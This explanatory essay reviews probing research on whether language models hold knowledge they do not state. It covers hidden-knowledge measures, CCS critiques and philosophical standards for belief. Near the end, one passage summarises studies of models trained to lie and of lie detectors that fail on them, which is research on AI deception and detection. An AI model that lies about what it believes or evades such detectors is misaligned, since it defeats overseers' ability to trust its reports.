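When a probe reads the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model may have the right answer and fail to use it. Some researchers hold that this often happens with facts. On their view, a model can know a fact that plays no part in its answer, so a probe can reveal what the model knows without reading what drives its answers. Part of the evidence comes from probes that choose among a model's own candidate answers. Two studies from 2026 that use no probes find that facts missing from a model's direct answers often appear when the model gets a different prompt or writes out some reasoning first.

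### Probing the answer itself

Marks and Tegmark applied their truth probes to statements that researchers had written. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models write their own answers to questions, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both the base versions and those trained to follow instructions. Their ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic word problems, film reviews and sentences with a pronoun that looks ambiguous.

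A free-form answer may be a whole sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the activation at the end of the question or answer. Orgad and colleagues read it at the "exact answer" tokens, which determine whether the answer is right (here, the tokens of "Hartford"). For the instruction-trained Mistral, this raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.71 (at the last generated token) to 0.85, and on arithmetic from 0.74 to 0.92. The best score based on the model's output reached only 0.75 on either dataset.

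The probe doesn't always have an advantage. In the base version of Mistral, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer detected trivia errors as well as the probe (0.85, against 0.84 for the probe). The choice of token may also matter less for other questions about these signals. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, compared probes just before the exact answer, at its last token and at the end of the whole answer, and found consistent trends at all three.

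A probe can detect a model's errors without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.76 on trivia at the end of the question, before the model had generated anything. They interpret this as a sign of whether the model can answer the question at all. Suppose a probe registers only how familiar a question's subject is, and a model gets 100 familiar questions right and 100 obscure ones wrong. The probe's AUROC over those 200 answers is a perfect 1.0. But it gives "Hartford" and "New Haven" the same score as answers to the question about Connecticut's capital, so it can't identify the right one. A probe shows that a model has the right answer only if it scores that answer above wrong answers to the same question.

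### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues tested this by sampling 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it. They then selected the answer the probe scored as most likely to be right. They compared this choice with a random pick from the 30, a majority vote among them, and greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token.

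They also sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers, such as the same wrong answer at least half the time or more than ten different answers. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the instruction-trained Mistral on trivia.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
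| Mostly one wrong answer, right one at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many different answers, right one among them | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, but the probe chose Blaenavon. On their project page, Orgad and colleagues take results like this as a hint that the model knows the right answer but something makes it generate the wrong one. They suggest in the paper that, because models are trained to predict likely tokens, a tendency to produce likely text may override whatever favours the truth.

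The row for all questions is the fair comparison, and there the probe beats a majority vote by four points. The lower rows overstate the probe's advantage because they group questions by how often the model gives the right answer, and a majority vote is bound to fail where most of the answers are wrong. Where the model is mostly right, the probe does worse than the vote because it sometimes overrules a correct majority. On the same trivia questions, the probe beats the vote by two points for the instruction-trained Llama, ties it for the base Llama, and does three points worse for the base Mistral. On arithmetic, the probe leads by 8 to 13 points in three of the models and has no lead in the instruction-trained Llama.

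Other probes predicted the pattern itself from the greedy answer. They were quite good at recognising questions that the model answers in many different ways (an AUROC of 0.84 for the instruction-trained Mistral), but much weaker at recognising questions where it keeps giving the same wrong answer (0.67, and only 0.59 in both base models). These persistent errors would be the most striking cases of unused knowledge, and they are also among the hardest to detect.

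If all these probes read one general representation of truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets and took the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which counts a reversed ranking as a success and can't fall below 0.5. Most of the results were above 0.5, but after they subtracted the AUROC of a score based only on the model's logits, little transfer remained except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

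"LLMs Know More Than They Show" concludes that models encode truth in several ways, each specific to a skill, rather than along a single direction. If so, a model could still know more than it states, but a researcher would need labelled examples for each skill to find out. The evidence is that probes transfer weakly between datasets, which would also happen if each probe had learned something peculiar to its own dataset.

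### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge precisely enough to measure. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. A question about the fact has a set of right answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones, in this case the names of other cities. A scoring function S uses information from the model to give each candidate answer a number. For a question q, they define

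K_q = (number of right-wrong pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of right-wrong pairs)

K is the average of K_q over different phrasings of the question. K* is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, so it marks facts the model knows perfectly by that score. K_q is like an AUROC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

The definition of hidden knowledge depends on what information the score uses. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. An internal score can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

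average K (internal score) > largest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. Strictly, this requires a comparison with every possible external score, and an experiment can try only a few.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, all computed from the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts this for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. For the third, P(True), they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability of the option that means "correct". Their internal score is the output of a linear probe on the model's activation after it has processed the question and the proposed answer.

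Defining knowledge by ranking avoids a weakness of judging statements one at a time. A model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, and a probe can classify many single statements correctly by detecting uncertainty. Neither ability is enough to rank every right answer to a question above every wrong one. Like AUROC, a ranking also needs no cut-off between true and false.

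### Questions, candidates and training pairs

The test used about 1,700 questions on four relations: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A question about a person's spouse has billions of possible answers, while one about a country's capital has only about 200. They tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

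For each question they generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. This produces wrong candidates that the model does sometimes give, whereas names picked at random would often be too easy to reject. For 64% of questions the samples didn't include the recorded right answer, so they added it by hand. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled the candidates as right or wrong. Its accuracy was over 99%, which is easier to reach because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1. But a check by hand found that 91% to 100% of the answers it labelled right were right, depending on the relation.

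What a probe learns depends on the answers used to train it. One common method pairs the recorded answer to each question with a made-up wrong one. The model would rarely generate the made-up answers, so the probe might learn to detect which answers the model is likely to generate. Another method labels answers that the model did generate. The right answers come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe might learn to distinguish those questions, like the familiarity probe in the earlier example.

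Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions whose answers the model probably knew, keeping 2,000 for which the model's greedy answer exactly matched the recorded one. They used that answer as the right example. For the wrong example, they sampled 200 more answers at temperature 2, which makes unlikely words more common, and chose a wrong one at random. They filtered the training questions so that the probe couldn't learn the test facts from them.

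They give these reasons as possible risks and did not test whether the other methods would have done worse. Their own pairs don't fully separate correctness from likelihood either, since the model usually assigns a higher probability to its greedy answer than to a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2. But a probe that had learned only likelihood should rank answers no better than the generation probability, and their probe ranked them better.

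### The Volvo B58

One question for Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The model's samples included "Volvo", which counts as right, but never "Volvo Buses", the recorded answer. These are the scores for all six candidates:

| Candidate | Label | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
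|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders three pairs correctly. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and ranks "Volvo" above two, so it orders five pairs correctly. The probe orders all eight correctly, so K* is 1.

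All of the probe's scores are below 0.5, the usual cut-off, so a researcher who used it to judge single statements would conclude that both right answers were false, even though the probe ranks both above every wrong answer. The gap also depends on the choice of candidates. If the only candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would rank them correctly and the gap would disappear.

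The example illustrates the measure but is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Both right answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a probe that only detected this repetition would also score 8/8.

### How large the gap is

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 40% in relative terms. For example, if the best external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

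P(True) was the best of the external scores in every case, and in Llama it came much closer to the probe than the other two did. So part of what a model fails to generate shows up in its output when someone asks it to check an answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap against this best score, but an output score they didn't try might narrow it.

In the most extreme cases, a model ranks the answers perfectly but practically never generates a correct one. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as such a case if none of the 1,000 samples was right, the recorded answer had a generation probability below 1%, and K* was 1 by the probe's score. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions. An answer with a 0.3% chance per sample would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so nearly all of these answers must be less likely than that.

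Luck probably explains few of these cases. A random ranking puts one right answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is small when there are many candidates, although the Volvo question had only four wrong ones. The probe could also have learned to favour the style of name used in the database that supplied the recorded answers, because the right examples in its training set all matched the database's wording. This might raise an added answer's rank, but it wouldn't be enough to put it first where other candidates are also well-formed names.

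Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether picking the candidate answer that the probe scored highest would improve the models' answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
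| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, right answer added by hand | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers by probe score improved accuracy over greedy decoding by an average of 12% in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. When Gekhman and colleagues added right answers that the models had not generated, the relative gain rose to about 52%. This isn't a usable method, because it requires already knowing the right answer, but it indicates how much accuracy the models lose by never generating answers that the probe would have chosen.

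The results for Gemma suggest some caution about K. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, improving by one point over greedy decoding and half a point over choosing the answer with the highest generation probability. K counts every pair that a score ranks correctly, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which candidate ranks first. A probe can therefore rank many more pairs correctly without finding many more right answers.

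### Recognising an answer and producing it

The probe in *Inside-Out* reads an activation that the model computes after receiving both the question and a candidate answer. When the model starts to generate its own answer, it has only the question, so what the probe reads may not exist in the activations at that point, even if the model's parameters contain what is needed to compute it. The experiment shows that a model can process a right answer differently from wrong ones once it receives them, but not that the right answer was available during generation and the model did not use it.

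Gekhman and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their finding to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a word but can't retrieve it. They count recognition as knowledge, which is reasonable, since we would say that someone who always picks the right answer from hundreds of plausible ones knows it. But they didn't try to correct the model's answers by changing its activations, which is the only way to test whether the model could use what the probe reads.

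### Facts that a model can state in another context

If a model stores a fact that it fails to state, a different prompt might get the model to state it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Outside researchers can't read the activations of such closed models, so the team inferred what each model had stored from its answers alone.

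The test used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. The model then had to either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the text. In two, the answer was the entity that comes later in the source (where did Oasis play its first gig?). The other two were reverse questions (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

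A model answered each question eight times and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A model counted as encoding a fact if it passed either of the two tasks with the Wikipedia text, and as knowing the fact if it passed all four questions. The researchers turned reasoning off for the encoding tasks so that a model couldn't work out the fact step by step. They ran the four questions both with and without reasoning.

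The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and more of the errors came from facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall.

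Some of this gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model succeeds on each task or question for 90% of facts, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tasks for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²), but answer all four questions correctly for only 66% (0.9⁴). These figures are close to those of the strongest models, even though the example treats every task and question as equally hard. Real results on the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

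The same arithmetic affects the comparison between popular and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of facts from the least visited. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to reach. But a modestly lower pass rate on each task for rare facts would also produce a small gap under the lenient definition of encoding and a large one under the strict definition of recall.

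Reverse questions give better evidence, because the study compares them with direct questions by the same standard. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked direct questions but 74% when asked reverse ones. When the models had to choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The models therefore seem to have the association in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in the reverse direction.

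Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's activations. If so, what a probe reads does shape the model's output, but only under other prompts. However, the Wikipedia text could help the model guess a fact as well as recall it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding facts that the preceding text made easy to guess.

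### Facts that appear after reasoning

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This difference is consistent with reasoning mainly helping a model reach facts it already stores, though the facts it had not encoded may also be harder to infer.

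Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, in which a user can turn reasoning on or off without changing the parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult factual questions, and the questions from EntityQuestions covered the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*. Most questions need only one fact, so reasoning couldn't help much by breaking them into steps.

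The measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. The advantage of reasoning persisted up to 100 samples, and it often grew. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew, because repeated sampling without reasoning would eventually find the same answers. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k, as with Qwen3 on SimpleQA-Verified. It did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, although there were too few of these for a firm comparison.

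Part of the benefit comes from generating more tokens, which gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Its accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the reasoning mode on doesn't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

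With its ordinary reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Over repeated samples, however, filler of any length did worse than ordinary reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to what they call factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

They tested this by extracting the facts from the model's reasoning, removing any statement that gave away the answer, and giving the model the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. For example, with reasoning off, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but it named the right one when given facts about the other kings from its own earlier reasoning.

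The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when a search-based check found every fact in the reasoning correct, and 32.2% were right when it found at least one false. Hard questions explain some of that difference, since they produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question.

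These results make it more plausible that models store facts they don't state, including some that repeated sampling without reasoning would rarely find. They don't show that the answer was already in the activations when the model answered directly, because both filler and related facts give the model more to compute with. Like Calderon and colleagues, the researchers infer stored knowledge from what models output, and neither study tests whether a probe would find the same facts.

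## The view that probes find something other than the model's knowledge

Sceptics think that a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may have found a feature that just happens to match the labels, such as whether people commonly believe a statement or what a character in the prompt would say. Both of the previous views assume that such a probe has found what the model takes to be true. Sceptics argue that a probe's accuracy and logical consistency can't show whether it reads the model's knowledge or something else in the activations, though they don't claim that models have no knowledge. Philosophers sympathetic to this worry have proposed further tests, all of which check whether the model uses what the probe reads.

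### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies CCS

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) requires a feature that gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would do this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no classification of the questions does.

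Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. They prove that a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has zero CCS loss and answers every question with h(q).

The variable h is 1 if a question mentions a city and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for "Are cats mammals?" and 1 for "Is Paris in France?"

| Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
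| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | yes |

The loss is at its minimum, yet the probe gets one of the two questions wrong, and reversing its answers would make it get the other one wrong instead. The same argument works for any number of questions and any h, because one of the two probabilities for each question is always 1 and the other 0, so they add up to 1 and the smaller is 0.

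A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to match any labelling of the questions by replacing p with 1 − p on both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from the label. The consistency term is the square of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, so it doesn't change, because the replacement only flips the sign inside the square. The confidence term in the original loss favours probabilities near 0 over those near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it to treat the two alike. With that correction, the replacement leaves the whole loss unchanged. A probe that has found the model's knowledge therefore has the same loss as some other probe that labels the same questions at random.

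Defenders of CCS can reply that it trains only a linear probe rather than searching through all possible probes. If there are many more texts than probe weights, a linear probe can't produce arbitrary labels and has to rely on features that the model represents linearly. Truth might be one of the few such features that reverse between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems show only that the rival probes exist, not that training finds them. But defenders who make this reply concede that the loss alone doesn't single out truth. What CCS finds then depends on which suitable features are prominent in the activations, and only experiments can show that.

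### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each setting, they trained 50 linear CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried two methods that don't use logical consistency. Both work on the difference between the two activations in each pair. K-means sorts these differences into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which they vary most.

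The first experiment used film reviews, which the probes had to classify as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. All three methods had classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations before these words were added, but accuracy then fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the pairs mostly by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

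Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a CCS probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to score the "positive" text high if it ends in "Banana" and low if it ends in "Shed", and do the reverse for the "negative" text. It therefore has to read a combination of the label and the added word. This weakens the defenders' reply, because if linear probes can read even combinations as arbitrary as this, there are more features a probe could find instead of truth.

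The effect did not appear in every case. When the task was to classify texts by topic, PCA and k-means still found the right topics in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topics and sometimes the added word. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS probes also learned it.

In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated whether Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. From Chinchilla's activations, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment after just one such statement. T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not track an opinion at all. Alice's opinion and the label each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and a probe that only detected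 whether the two words matched would give the same results.

The third experiment removes that cue, since the prompt never gives Alice's opinion of the text. It shows examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, but they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the methods stayed accurate. However, a probe for what the model takes to be true might also give Alice's answer. Each text ends with a claim about what she says, such as that she says "Choice 2", and that claim is true if she would say it.

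The fourth experiment used questions from TruthfulQA and changed only the instructions. Telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the wording wouldn't matter if the methods detected knowledge. This is their least convincing test, because an instruction to avoid myths could well change what the model computes about an answer.

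These experiments answer much of the defenders' reply, since linear probes on real models still learned the wrong feature. However, the researchers planted most of these features and made them prominent, so the results don't show how often a probe would go wrong on ordinary data. They also don't show that the right answer was missing from the activations. A probe trained with labels did well throughout, although Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy only on the training data.

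Logical consistency seems to contribute little even when CCS works. Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' results. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also give the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

Later evidence on how stable CCS is has been mixed. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful statement with a harmless one that either negated it or made an opposing claim in different words. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS separated harmful and harmless statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers. In smaller models, it did so in only 1.6% of layers.

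They also measured contradiction, roughly the chance that the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. A perfect probe scores 0, and an uninformative probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5. In the larger models, the median contradiction was 0.41 at an accuracy of 75% or more, not far below 0.5.

On the other hand, the larger models' contradiction scores changed by only 0.073 on average between the set of pure negations and a set that also included rewordings, whereas replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes respond to what negation means. But their labels mark harm rather than truth, and a probe for what is socially acceptable to say would fit these results equally well.

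### Failures on negated statements

The CCS theorem doesn't apply to probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on negated statements. They followed Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) method, which uses small neural networks as probes, and applied it to the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. The statements covered seven subjects, including animals, cities, companies and scientific facts.

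They first trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the seventh, both as written and with "not" added. Then they made the tests easier by changing the training data. For the test on negated facts, for example, the training data now included the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies. All figures are percentages, and guessing would give about 50.

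| Statements tested | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, more help | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, more help | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

In five of the six tests without extra help, the probes did worse than guessing on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

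Bürger and colleagues later explained much of this failure by finding two truth directions, one of which reverses under negation. The training data also contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and only around 3% negated ones, so a probe could misclassify the negated statements with little effect on its training accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that these probes failed to isolate truth, but it doesn't rule out a representation of truth in LLaMA that a better-trained probe could find.

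Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, effectively chance. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect "not". In layer 56, for example, the probes gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although about half of each kind were true.

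The normalisation in CCS is supposed to prevent this. It leaves little that a linear probe can use, but the reported figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use nonlinear differences. Levinstein and Herrmann say the other variants they tried gave similar results.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Adding negated statements to the training data fixes one problem that researchers happened to notice. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that others will remain, because researchers can train and test a supervised probe only on statements they can label with confidence. That excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or a forecast of what a higher minimum wage would do to unemployment. On the statements that remain, many properties nearly coincide with truth:

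- the statement is true and commonly believed;
- the statement is true and easy to check online;
- scientists accept the statement;
- a particular person believes the statement.

A probe for any of these could do very well on the test set. It might even score higher than a probe for truth, because some labels are wrong. One of the datasets includes the statement that humans have five senses, a common belief that is not clearly true. If the label repeats a popular mistake, a probe for popular belief is scored as correct on that example.

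Requiring logical consistency doesn't rule out these alternatives. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. The same holds with any other property in place of "commonly believed". Requiring more laws of probability to hold would rule out some candidates, but a set of beliefs can satisfy all of these laws and still belong to someone other than the model.

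Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that replace CCS to have the same problem. Predicting text from the internet requires predicting what people with different political groups, cultures and superstitions will write, so it would help a model to represent what each of them believes. If those beliefs are represented as consistently as the model's own, a search for consistent beliefs can't identify which are the model's. This argument is plausible, but the Alice experiments give it only limited support.

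Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) test the worry more directly with role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when they compared correct and incorrect answers to the same character prompt. A probe that fails here may be following the character's beliefs, or it may have learned some other feature that went along with truth in its training data.

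### Whether there are beliefs to find

Levinstein and Herrmann have doubts about probes, but they don't conclude that models lack beliefs, which they treat as a separate question. They reject the argument, made by Bender and colleagues in 2021 and Shanahan in 2022, that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next words. That argument confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still forms beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money. Tracking what is true could similarly help a model predict text.

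Philosophers have described situations in which selection favours accurate beliefs, and others in which it favours inaccurate beliefs or none at all. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. The failure of a particular probe doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, because the probe itself may be faulty.

Testing a belief detector requires a model whose beliefs are already known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to lie, after checking in their written reasoning that they believed something other than what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that judged the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the check favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning.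 Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Why philosophers add a use condition

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap between information and belief with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing his predictions. The nephew's forecasts come entirely from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, training rewards a probe for turning a model's activations into accurate labels, whether or not the model itself uses the activations that way.

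Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria that rule out such cases. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property;
2. the model uses that information to perform a task;
3. it can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. The second exists because people appeal to representations to explain what a model does, and information that doesn't affect the model's performance can't explain its behavior. Harding's test for use is a form of erasure.

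Nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore proposes reducing the information available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as every accurate linear probe that is no larger than necessary. This guards against deleting one copy of the information while the model uses another but, like LEACE, it doesn't identify the copy that the model uses.

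The third criterion allows representations to explain errors as well as successes. If BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, one explanation would be that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a word wrongly. Similarly, if a model holds a false belief, a truth probe that reads the belief correctly will classify the false statement as true, which lowers its measured accuracy. The most accurate probe therefore may not be the one that best reads what the model believes.

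Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps information and something close to use but drops misrepresentation, partly because even a mostly inaccurate representation can produce reliable success on some tasks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an older tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. But the idle number in the two-number model from the first section would then represent truth too, so finding a representation in this sense doesn't show what drives a model's answers.

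Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence (as between a statement and its negation), uniformity across topics, and use by the model. A representation can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief.

They include use because they are interested in beliefs as guides to action. In their account, a model represents truth if it internally tags sentences as true or false and the tag helps determine what it outputs. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. An employer would want to know whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation, and couldn't learn this from a tag that had no influence on the output.

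### Knowing a name without recalling it

Suppose a woman meets a former colleague and can't recall his name. She would recognize it immediately in a list, and an hour later she remembers it. Most people would say that she knew the name all along, even though it had no effect on how she greeted him. But if knowledge had to contribute to the answer a person gives at that moment, she wouldn't have known it. A sensible use condition must therefore require only that the information contribute to some answer, not necessarily the current one.

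Both sets of standards allow for this. Harding defines use relative to a task, so the name can count as used for recognition but not for recall. Herrmann and Levinstein require a truth tag to help determine the model's output, but they don't say it must affect every output. A sceptic therefore can't conclude that the model didn't know the right answer just because a piece of information had no effect on a wrong one.

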